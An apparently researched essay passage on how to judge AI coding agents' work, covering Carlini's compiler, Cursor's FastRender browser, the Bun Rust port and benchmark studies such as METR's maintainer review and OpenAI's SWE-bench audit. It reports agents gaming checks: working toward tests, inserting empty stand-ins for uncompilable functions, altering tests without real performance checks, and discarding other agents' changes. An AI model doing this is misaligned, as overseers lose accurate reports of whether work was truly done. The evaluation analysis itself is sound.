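Lattner thought some design choices showed the agents working towards the tests instead of general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suite. Regehr had considered it quite possible that the design was too specialised to repair, but 11 small changes were enough to fix it for the kind of C that his tools generate, which suggests that the basic structure was sound. But his tools generate only valid programs from part of the language, so his result doesn't address the weakness that Jones found.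 Overall, Regehr thought many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months, but that people who work on production compilers would not find it useful even as a prototype.

Speed was harder to judge. A benchmark on harshanu.space compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran the same 42 database operations on each version. Both versions gave the same answers, but GCC's, compiled without optimisation, took 10.3 seconds and the other took over two hours. Nearly all of that time went into one query, which took 0.047 seconds in GCC's version and 7,432 seconds in the other. Without this query, the other version was roughly ten times slower.

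harshanu.space explains the slow query by inefficient code that runs about a billion times. But an ordinary processor can't get through a billion steps of a database engine in 0.047 seconds, so GCC's version must have answered the query by a much shorter route. Claude's compiler may have mistranslated something that SQLite uses to choose its method, which would leave the answer right and the method terrible. That is only an inference from the timings. On a much smaller program, Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, found the compiler's output 12% faster than GCC's without optimisation and 2.76 times slower than GCC's with it.

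harshanu.space also failed to produce a working Linux kernel. The new compiler accepted all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 broken references. Carlini's set-up may have differed in ways that mattered, so this doesn't show that his kernel never started. It does show that a competent outsider following the published code could get stuck. ndesaulniers, a Hacker News commenter who spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build Linux, was impressed, but named the correctness of the compiled code as the next milestone.

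### A browser in a week

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had published a larger project, the FastRender browser, a few weeks earlier. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on "building a web browser from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code.

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, had first tried a system much like Carlini's, in which equal agents claimed tasks. The agents held their claims too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. When he removed the claims, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. He then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each finished one task without regard to the rest, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

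Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said on X that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman reports that the post had over 6 million views. Two days after Lin's article appeared, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code did not compile and that an attempt to build it stopped with 34 errors. It found no commit (recorded change to the code) among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly, and no instructions for building the program. Cursor had never explicitly said that the browser worked, but its article included a video of the browser and described "meaningful progress".

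Cursor soon added instructions. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly and mostly correctly, with visible glitches. According to nindalf, a Hacker News commenter, Lin had by then repaired the build by hand. If so, the version Willison tried was not purely the work of unattended agents.

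In an interview published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that making every commit compile would have forced the agents to wait for one another, so the system tolerated small errors that other agents fixed a few commits later. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At that pace, 100 commits cover only a few minutes, so embedding-shapes had searched a small part of the project's history. The agents had also worked from screenshots of pages drawn by the browser, which could only have come from versions that compiled. The suspicion that the program had never compiled was therefore probably wrong, though Cursor could have prevented it by naming one version that did.

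### What "from scratch" covered

Truell had said that the browser's engine was "from-scratch", including its handling of HTML, its page layout and a custom JavaScript engine. Among the program's dependencies, nindalf found HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and a link to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that FastRender was just a more roundabout version of Servo.

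Lin replied in the same discussion that the JavaScript engine was custom and that the agents had written large parts of the browser, including code to apply CSS styles, handle several kinds of page layout, and draw text and graphics. He did not list HTML parsing, which Truell had claimed. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, confirmed that FastRender used his code for two modern kinds of layout and said the older kinds looked like custom code similar to Servo's. Willison thought the glitches showed that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine.

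So Truell's description and the charge that the program merely called other people's code were both partly wrong. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. One agent had added QuickJS because it was waiting for others to finish the custom engine. Another had turned JavaScript off, so neither engine contributed to the pages Lin showed in the interview.

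### One person, one agent, three days

The person behind the embedding-shapes post then built a browser too. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this person directed a single Codex agent for three days, and the agent wrote about 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser used no Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison tried it on his own blog, as he had done with FastRender.

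| | FastRender | One-agent browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | about 2,000 at peak | 1 |
| Time | about a week for the longest run | 3 days |
| Lines of code | 1 million to over 3 million | about 20,000 |
| Rust libraries | Servo's parsers, Taffy and others | none |
| Human direction | none during a run, according to Lin | one engineer throughout |
| Willison's blog | mostly correct, with a quotation mark displayed wrongly | everything in place, with one image missing |

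A single page is limited evidence for comparing the two browsers, and FastRender may handle many pages that the smaller one can't. The smaller project also doesn't show that an agent could build a browser alone, since a skilled engineer was directing it. But it removes the main reason to be impressed by FastRender's scale. Willison had thought a browser would require millions of lines of code and an elaborate system of agents. In a later discussion that included Imustaskforhelp, he said he was still waiting for a convincing example of what a swarm of agents can do.

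### Why line counts mislead

Published figures for the size of FastRender differ. Lin reported over a million lines in 1,000 files, Truell more than 3 million in thousands of files, and Willison later about 1.6 million lines of Rust. The counts may come from different days or include different code, since the repository also held copies of existing libraries. A reader who knows only that the browser has "millions of lines" can't tell how many of them the agents wrote or how many the browser needs.

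A large line count can make a result seem more valuable than it is. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) put the browser at over 3 million lines and estimated that people would need about 110 years of combined work to write that much Rust, or about 27,000 lines per person per year. At that rate, the one-agent browser would take one person about nine months, less than a hundredth of the time for FastRender. Nothing in Willison's two tests suggests a difference of that size. The estimate measures the work of typing and debugging those particular lines, which matters only if someone needs them.

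Agents also produce useless lines of code. One reader of FastRender's code found the same data type defined in two places. Carlini noticed that models often reimplement existing functions, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates. The optimisation code in his compiler had no effect in Jones's tests but still adds to the line count.

If two programs do the same job, the one with fewer lines is usually the better demonstration, because extra lines make a program harder to change later. Software Improvement Group, using a tool it sells, gave FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. The company estimates that a typical change to FastRender would take about four times as long as in a well-built system.

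### Chosen projects and loose standards

Compilers and browsers are difficult to build, but people also choose them because they suit agents. Lattner says compilers are unusually easy to learn from existing code because they have clear layers, consistent names and an obvious test of success. Lin picked a browser partly because its behaviour is well specified and anyone can see whether a page looks right. The FastRender repository contained the official web standards for the agents to consult. Success on such a project is weaker evidence that agents could build a payroll system when some of its rules are known only to the people who run it.

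Readers seldom hear about failed projects, so publication adds the kind of selection that supporters of controlled tests object to. Carlini's account is better than most in this respect because he describes what earlier models failed to do. MirrorCode deals with the problem more thoroughly, but only for programs with an original for the agents to copy.

Loose standards of success cause as much trouble. "It compiles Linux" could mean that the compiler accepts every file, that the files link into a kernel, that the kernel starts, or that the compiler does all of this without GCC. Everyone agrees that Claude's compiler meets the first standard. Carlini reports that it also meets the second and third, but it doesn't meet the fourth on x86. Critics can choose a misleading standard too. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't handle the "hello world" example in its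 own instructions, and hundreds of people endorsed the complaint. The example failed because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. That is an embarrassing fault in a product, but it is very weak evidence about whether agents can write a compiler.

The point where a project breaks down is also less informative than supporters suggest. Carlini found that Opus 4.6 kept breaking old features of a compiler as it added new ones. A few weeks later, Regehr half expected Codex to make the same compiler worse, but it fixed 11 bugs, guided only by short failing examples and two reliable compilers for comparison. The two results are compatible, because small repairs are easier than new features. But Codex was also a different model, and it worked on one isolated bug at a time. The limit Carlini found therefore applies to one model, with one harness and one way of dividing the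 work, and changing any of these might have got the project further.

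## The case for counting only software in use

People who count only software in use would exclude both the compiler and the browser, because nobody has to rely on either. They think the useful evidence begins when other people run a program for their own purposes and would lose something if it failed. The payroll system's test suite covers the cases that a programmer thought of, but users create others, such as when a clerk corrects a typing mistake on the day she made it.

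Use also tests a program a very large number of times. If runs are independent, a suite of 60,000 tests has about a 6% chance of triggering a fault that appears once in a million runs, while ten million runs by users are almost certain to trigger it. This comparison overstates the value of use, since users repeat the same few actions and don't report everything that goes wrong. Even so, a program that millions of people run every day is exposed to far more combinations of data, hardware and other software than its developers could arrange.

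Then someone has to maintain the program. Tax rules change, libraries release new versions and users ask for features. If the design is poor, each change takes longer and causes more regressions, and users notice. Carlini's agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, but a benchmark run or demonstration usually stops before maintenance begins.

Supporters of this view also consider continued use harder to fake than a benchmark score or a demo, because faults affect the people who use the software. A developer can tune an agent to a benchmark or publish the best of twenty runs, but would struggle to persuade an employer to keep using payroll software that miscalculates salaries.

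One large project is a fairly direct test of the view, because AI agents rewrote a program that already had millions of downloads a month.

### Why Bun's creator wanted to leave Zig

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, for instance on a company's servers. It also installs libraries, runs tests and packages code for release. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, in the programming language Zig. By July 2026, it had over 22 million downloads a month, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner works there. Most of the figures about the port to Rust are his, so they are a company's account of work done on its own product with its own model.

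Bun had trouble managing memory. JavaScript frees memory automatically once a program can no longer reach it, whereas a Zig programmer has to free it explicitly, and Bun has to combine the two approaches. If Bun's code fails to free memory it no longer needs, the program *leaks* memory and may grow until it runs out. If the code frees memory too early, it may later read or overwrite other data stored there. Sumner's team already ran memory checks on every commit and random tests around the clock, but these bugs kept appearing.

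Rust's compiler rejects many programs that free memory too early or twice, and Rust runs clean-up code automatically when a value goes out of use. Sumner estimated that a port by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features. He says he would never have started one. In May 2026, he set out to spend a week testing whether an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 could do the port.

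### From 1,448 files to a passing test suite

Excluding comments, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner decided to translate everything into Rust at once and keep the existing structure, so that the new code would resemble the old. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a porting guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, because Rust's compiler requires this information, while Zig leaves it to the programmer to keep track.

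After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on the rest. About two minutes later, agents sharing one copy of the repository were running version-control commands that hid or discarded one another's changes. He had Claude add a ban on such commands to the agents' instructions and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents each. At their fastest, the 64 agents, including reviewers, produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

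None of that code worked yet. The Zig version had compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster, and some of those parts had circular dependencies. When agents removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, working through them took about 12 hours, and Sumner and his team were asleep for much of that time. Some agents had taken a shortcut by putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions.

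Once everything compiled, the program crashed on startup. Agents got the basic commands working and then ran the test suite, about 100 files at a time. Some of the tests start 10,000 processes or use up every network connection a machine has, and Sumner's machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. When the agents moved to the project's shared test servers, which cover six combinations of operating system and processor, 972 test files failed, but two days later that number had fallen to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, the suite passed on all six and Sumner merged the port.

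This was Bun's existing test suite, written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks, and Sumner writes that the port skipped or deleted none of them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays a complaint that the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, which his statement doesn't rule out. Sumner describes one test that no longer fitted. It passed only if Bun gave an error on a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file successfully. Changing a test like that would be reasonable, so critics would have to show which other tests changed and how.

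The port added 1,009,272 lines to the repository. By the merge, the agents had written 690 million tokens, read 5.9 billion new ones and reread 72 billion that the system had stored from earlier requests. At Anthropic's public prices, these tokens would have cost about $165,000. Willison (2026) points out that Sumner, as an employee, didn't have to pay this. The figure excludes Sumner's own time and everything after the merge.

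### Bun in other people's programs

For someone who counts only software in use, the Rust version of Bun did not count until 17 June, when Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, that runs on it. Sumner reports that the median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun's unreleased version number, 1.4.0, and the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. His search supports the claim about deployment, but Sumner's report is still the only evidence that hardly anyone noticed.

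Claude Code is awkward evidence because Anthropic owns both programs, so no outside customer made the decision to combine them. However, Techzine cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Code reached annualised revenue of about $1 billion within months. Anthropic would have put that revenue at risk if it had combined the programs just to advertise a model and broken Claude Code.

Prisma, which sells database software, is an outside customer. Its service Prisma Compute runs customers' programs on Bun, pauses them when nobody is using them and resumes them when a request arrives. Prisma (2026) describes a serious fault in the Zig version. When database connections died during a pause, Bun still counted them as live, so new queries waited forever for a free connection, without an error message. This would be rare on most servers, but Prisma Compute pauses and resumes programs all the time.

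The Zig version also leaked memory. In one test, a program read the same stored file repeatedly with memory limited to 1 GiB. Under the Zig version, 1.3.14, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads, and in a longer run it grew until the system killed the program. Under the Rust version, memory use peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. Database connections also recovered after a pause.

Prisma therefore launched its public beta on the unreleased Rust version instead of the stable Zig one, and it opened the full service in August. Supporters of the view ask for this kind of evidence. A company that could lose customers hit faults that Bun's own tests had missed, compared the two versions and chose the new one. Prisma claims only that the failures it kept hitting went away. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing languages, since the two builds may have differed in other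 ways.

But the same report also suggests that a program can have serious faults and keep its users, so use doesn't prove quality. The leak and the dead connections were in the old Bun, which was already popular. Sumner measured another leak in version 1.3.14, of about 3 MB each time a program used Bun to package code. After 2,000 repetitions, that version held 6,745 MB of memory, while the Rust version held 609 MB. Users may stay because most of them never hit the faults or because they restart the program when it slows down.

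Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, also thought poorly of the old code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner used to jump into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve. Piirainen's critical essay, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Kelley describing the code as "Hacks on top of hacks". Kelley is hardly neutral, since Zig was losing one of its best-known projects. But if he is even partly right, Bun became popular despite its design, and users are slower to expose a bad design than the argument from maintenance implies.

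### 98 days to a stable release

The merge put the Rust code into Bun's main repository but not into a stable release, the version that a project recommends for general use. The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out 98 days later, on 20 August 2026. That wait was about nine times as long as the port had taken.

Piirainen, who had moved all his own development to Bun, wrote his essay shortly before then. He lists several release dates that Sumner had announced and missed, starting with 7 July, and says the gap since the previous stable version was the longest since 2022. In the month before he wrote, an automated account made 15,800 commits to Bun, and Sumner made 790. The project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen suspected that the port was mainly an advertisement for Claude.

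Some of the delay probably came from other work. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announces tools for processing images and controlling a web browser, and says that Bun passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. That list covers everything since version 1.3, so the team built some of it before the merge. Still, the 11 days measure the time to a passing test suite. It took another 98 days to get a version that Bun's developers would recommend to everybody.

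The extra work also makes it hard to say which improvements came from the port. In Claude Code, Bun 1.4 reduced median processor use from 5.8% to 2.5%, but Jarred Sumner and colleagues attribute this to changes in how Bun manages memory. In Sumner's July measurements, an earlier stage of the Rust version was only 2% to 5% faster than the last Zig version on a range of web servers and build tools.

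In July, Sumner counted 19 known regressions from the port, all fixed. By then the code had been running in Claude Code for three weeks. Nobody seems to have published a similar count since the stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) reports 202 fixed issues on 4 September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 on 10 October. These totals can include bugs from when Bun was written in Zig, so they don't measure how many the port introduced. But the fixes are evidence that the maintainers can still change the translated code. Version 1.4.3 also adds a large new component that checks TypeScript code for type errors, such as text where a number belongs. The component is a port of a Microsoft program and passes all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's official suite.

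*【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on the Japanese programming blog エンジニアノート, describes moving two small programs from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. Four things broke. For example, a function had disappeared, and Bun rejected a loosely written configuration file that it used to accept. The author repaired all four without changing the programs' logic. Some of the changes in Bun that caused this may have been deliberate, since its release notes list incompatible changes in 1.4. Two small programs are also weak evidence of how often larger ones broke.

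Critics have a stronger case about the state of the code. Rust lets a programmer mark a block as *unsafe*, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in such blocks, and Piirainen took this as a sign that the port had not delivered the promised memory safety. That share is small, but a mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory that safe code uses. However, Zig's compiler hadn't guaranteed memory safety for any of the old code, so the port was probably an improvement even in July.

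A contributor to the Zig forum discussion *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced idiomatic Rust. Bun got a close translation that still needs work, so the quoted cost covers only part of the job. Sumner had planned it that way and intended to tidy the code gradually after version 1.4. Prisma, which has contributed fixes to Bun, found the new code easier to work on than the old, but agrees that people still need to review it and rework parts of it.

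Admirers give more weight to the outcome. Willison quotes Paul Dix, who finds it astonishing that AI wrote a million lines and refined them over the next couple of months into reliable software on millions of machines, even though the agents had the original to compare with. The evidence supports most of this, since the port works for many people and has replaced the old version. But the latest of these reports came less than three months after the stable release, so it is too early to know whether the design will hold up over years of changes.

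### Where is all the new software?

Even a completely successful port is just one project. People who count only software in use often argue more broadly that if AI has made programmers much more productive, there should be much more software.

The software developer Mike Judge made this argument in his 2025 essay *Where's the Shovelware?* Shovelware is low-quality software made carelessly and in bulk. Judge looked at public counts of things like new apps and games and found no surge to match claims that AI had made programmers several times faster. If AI had sped up even careless programming that much, app stores should have been filling with new programs, even if few of them were good or popular.

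The argument works only if coding time limits the number of releases, and it may not. A developer who finishes in half the time can spend the rest on testing, old bugs or something other than programming. Flat release counts in 2025 were therefore good evidence against a general speed-up of several times, but weak evidence about what AI systems could write when asked. The agents of 2025 were also much weaker than those that ported Bun.

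In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. These three measures cover successive stages in getting software to users. Developers write and change code, then publish some of it as a release, which people may then download.

If the same developers increased their activity by 180% and their releases by 30%, they would be doing 2.8 times as much activity for 1.3 times as many releases, which is more than twice as much activity per release. The typical change is presumably smaller, since 180% is the top of the range. Even so, measuring useful output by the volume of code probably overstates the benefit by a good deal.

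The result also partly answers Judge's question. Releases did go up, and the increase would be impressive if activity had not gone up so much more. A supporter of this view can reply that the flat downloads matter, not the releases. That is consistent with the principle, but it is a stricter test than Judge's, which shovelware could have passed.

Activity could grow faster than releases for several reasons, which have different implications for AI ability. The extra code may be poor, so developers throw it away or keep repairing it. Or the code may be good but have to wait for people to review it and decide whether to publish it. Bun in the summer of 2026 looks more like the second case. An automated account made 15,800 commits in a month with no stable release, while thousands of pull requests were waiting, and a release that users adopted came out soon afterwards. A researcher who had stopped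 counting in early August would have recorded a great deal of activity but no stable release from it.

### Software that download counts miss

Downloads are a poor measure of a project like the Bun port, even after its release. The port replaced one version of Bun with another, and someone who upgrades counts as one download whether or not the new version leaks memory. If AI agents spent all their time improving existing programs, coding activity could rise a lot and releases somewhat while downloads stayed flat, which is the pattern Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. We can't tell from that pattern alone whether the extra activity is improving existing programs or being wasted.

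Many programs have no public downloads. The company with the payroll system doesn't publish it, so an agent's repair to the date-sorting function would produce no public release, although every employee would depend on it each month. The same goes for a script that a scientist writes for one experiment, or a tool that only a bank's staff use. A count of apps or downloads would miss such software, though a survey inside companies might find it.

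Adoption also depends on reputation and distribution. The port inherited Bun's users, and Anthropic could put it on millions of machines by updating Claude Code. Most of the people who run it there never compared it with anything, so a large number of users is weak evidence that anyone examined a rewritten program. An equally good runtime from an unknown developer would have started with no users and might have taken years to find any, so having few users is weak evidence that a new program is bad. Prisma's choice is more informative because Prisma chose freely, had a lot to lose, and first tested both versions on its own failures.

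Evidence from use also arrives late. Sumner's agents finished their translation in May, but most users could not judge a stable version until late August, and it may take several years to judge fairly how well the code can be maintained. By then, the evidence will show what a model from early 2026 could do. Someone deciding today whether to trust a new model with a codebase will seldom have such evidence about that model, and will have to rely on tests, demonstrations and the record of older models in use.

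## Whether passing tests means the work was done well

Anyone who relies on a test score needs to know how often the grader is wrong. A grader can accept bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). The payroll system's test suite accepts bad work when it passes a function that shuffles pay changes with the same date. It would reject good work if one of its tests called the function by a name that isn't in the specification, because a correct function with any other name would fail.

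These errors push a score in opposite directions. Suppose an agent does good work on a share g of the tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects a share r of the good work and wrongly accepts a share a of the bad. The score is then

g(1 − r) + (1 − g)a

If g is 60%, r is 10% and a is 30%, the score is 54% + 12% = 66%. That is only six points too high, even though the grader misjudged 18% of the tasks. A plausible score therefore doesn't prove that the grader works, so someone has to check its decisions.

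### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March, METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would merge code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The four active maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. Those projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

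METR asked the maintainers to review each change as they normally would and either accept it or request improvements. It didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the change, though they could sometimes have guessed. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

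Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they would reject some good patches whoever wrote them. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34% divided by 68%, or 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass its tests.

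After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap in METR's data was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the grader passed the models' work on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged it on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

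The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR's calculation treats the 68% baseline as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of good human patches, which is very unlikely given these data.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Contributors had usually revised the human patches in response to comments before a project merged them, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to meet maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. It argues that a reader who takes a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues will probably overestimate how useful the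 agent is, but it does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

### Why maintainers turned down working code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the project. Better tests could have caught these failures. Other patches worked but were too long, were hard to read or didn't follow the project's conventions. Ordinary tests don't check for these faults.

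To allow for maintainers being fussy about details, METR also counted a patch as good enough if a maintainer judged it to be more than 80% of the way to something mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the grader gave them. The gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 points for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's.

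*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of code that works but fails review. The task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user currently sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. Tests of the program's current output can't reveal this problem, because that output is correct.

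Such a fault matters if the claim is that Opus 4.8 can work on a codebase that people will keep changing, but not if the claim is only that it can write a program that prints warnings.

### Are the models getting better at this?

In METR's data, maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the difference went the other way. METR treats the result as weak evidence, which seems right.

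The blog Entropic Thoughts drew a much stronger conclusion from the same study. It found that a constant rate predicted the acceptance rates better than a steady rise did, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five language models are too few to support this, and the conclusion also ignores differences between rejected patches. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which is an improvement even if maintainers would still have rejected them.

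Using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each task takes a person, METR calculated a 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes if success means passing the grader, and about 8 minutes if it means approval by the maintainers. Most of the benchmark's tasks are short, so neither figure is precise, but the difference suggests that a time horizon based on tests can be several times longer than one based on maintainer approval.

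This evidence all concerns models from 2024 and 2025. The closest thing to a repeat with later models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 original tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out in advance what a patch must do for them to merge it. Tests, automatic checks and a language model then apply those criteria. A patch that misses any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for the criteria they meet, so a model's score can't be higher than the share of its patches that meet every essential requirement.

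In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. The best models of late 2026 therefore still often fail to meet maintainers' written standards in one attempt, although the older Claude Opus 5 had already reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified.

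The difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much of the code is bad. FrontierCode's tasks are harder, so a model may fail them because its code doesn't work. Cognition's scores combine those failures with failures of quality, whereas METR had maintainers judge patches that had already passed the tests. Models also run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary benchmarks are inadequate and that agents need a better product around them. The results make it unlikely that the gap METR found has closed, but they don't measure how much of it is left.

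### Merging is not proof either

Another possible measure is how many of an agent's pull requests real projects merge. This relies on maintainers' judgment, and maintainers, like tests, sometimes accept bad work and reject good work.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by agents after projects had merged them. The odds that one needed a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. That difference is modest, and the same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes. The changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged, which is more worrying for reviewers.

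Tests that agents write don't always help reviewers judge the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to make programs faster. Agents altered tests in more than a third of these changes, but only one change in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the new code was faster. FrontierCode guards against this by running the agent's tests on the original code, where they have to fail.

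Maintainers also reject agents' work for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests by hand and found that some were rejected because of how a project organises its work, and others for no recorded reason. Some were merged only after reviewers gave feedback or added their own code. Merge rates can therefore overstate an agent's ability when reviewers helped, or understate it when good code was rejected.

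### Tests that reject correct code

When models stopped improving much on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI suspected the tests might be at fault and audited them. It chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

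In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests load a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description didn't ask for. The original fix for one task in SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three separate issues. The tests cover all three, but the agent sees the description of only one. The other faulty tasks had a mixture of problems.

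Such tasks can make models look worse than they are. If all 82 were impossible, an honest score on the 500-task benchmark could not exceed about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these tasks are presumably hard rather than impossible, and a model may guess a name from the conventions in the surrounding code or remember the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that it seemed to know from the project's later release notes. The highest scores on this benchmark therefore partly measure how well models guess or remember what the tests require.

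Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged a fix for every issue in the benchmark. Those fixes show that each problem had a solution, but not that the description alone was enough to work out what the tests would require.

METR's study and OpenAI's audit seem to conflict, but their results are compatible because they used different samples and asked different questions. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. Those patches came from METR's pilot and a later check, and weaker models often fail because their code is wrong. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are a common reason for that. METR also asked whether a particular patch was good, while OpenAI asked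 whether the tests could reject a good one, and a patch can be bad even if the tests are faulty.

The sample is also very small, and one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 19%. METR assumed in its main analysis that the grader never rejects good work, and correcting for the one case made little difference to its results. That assumption would be less safe for today's best models, because as a model gets better, fewer of its failures come from bad code and a larger share may come from bad tests.

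### The replacement had the same problem

After its audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the benchmark was designed to avoid the older one's faults. Its tasks come from code that AI companies were less likely to have used for training, and people wrote a list of requirements for each task and checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. The best models solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks at first and 80.3% eight months later.

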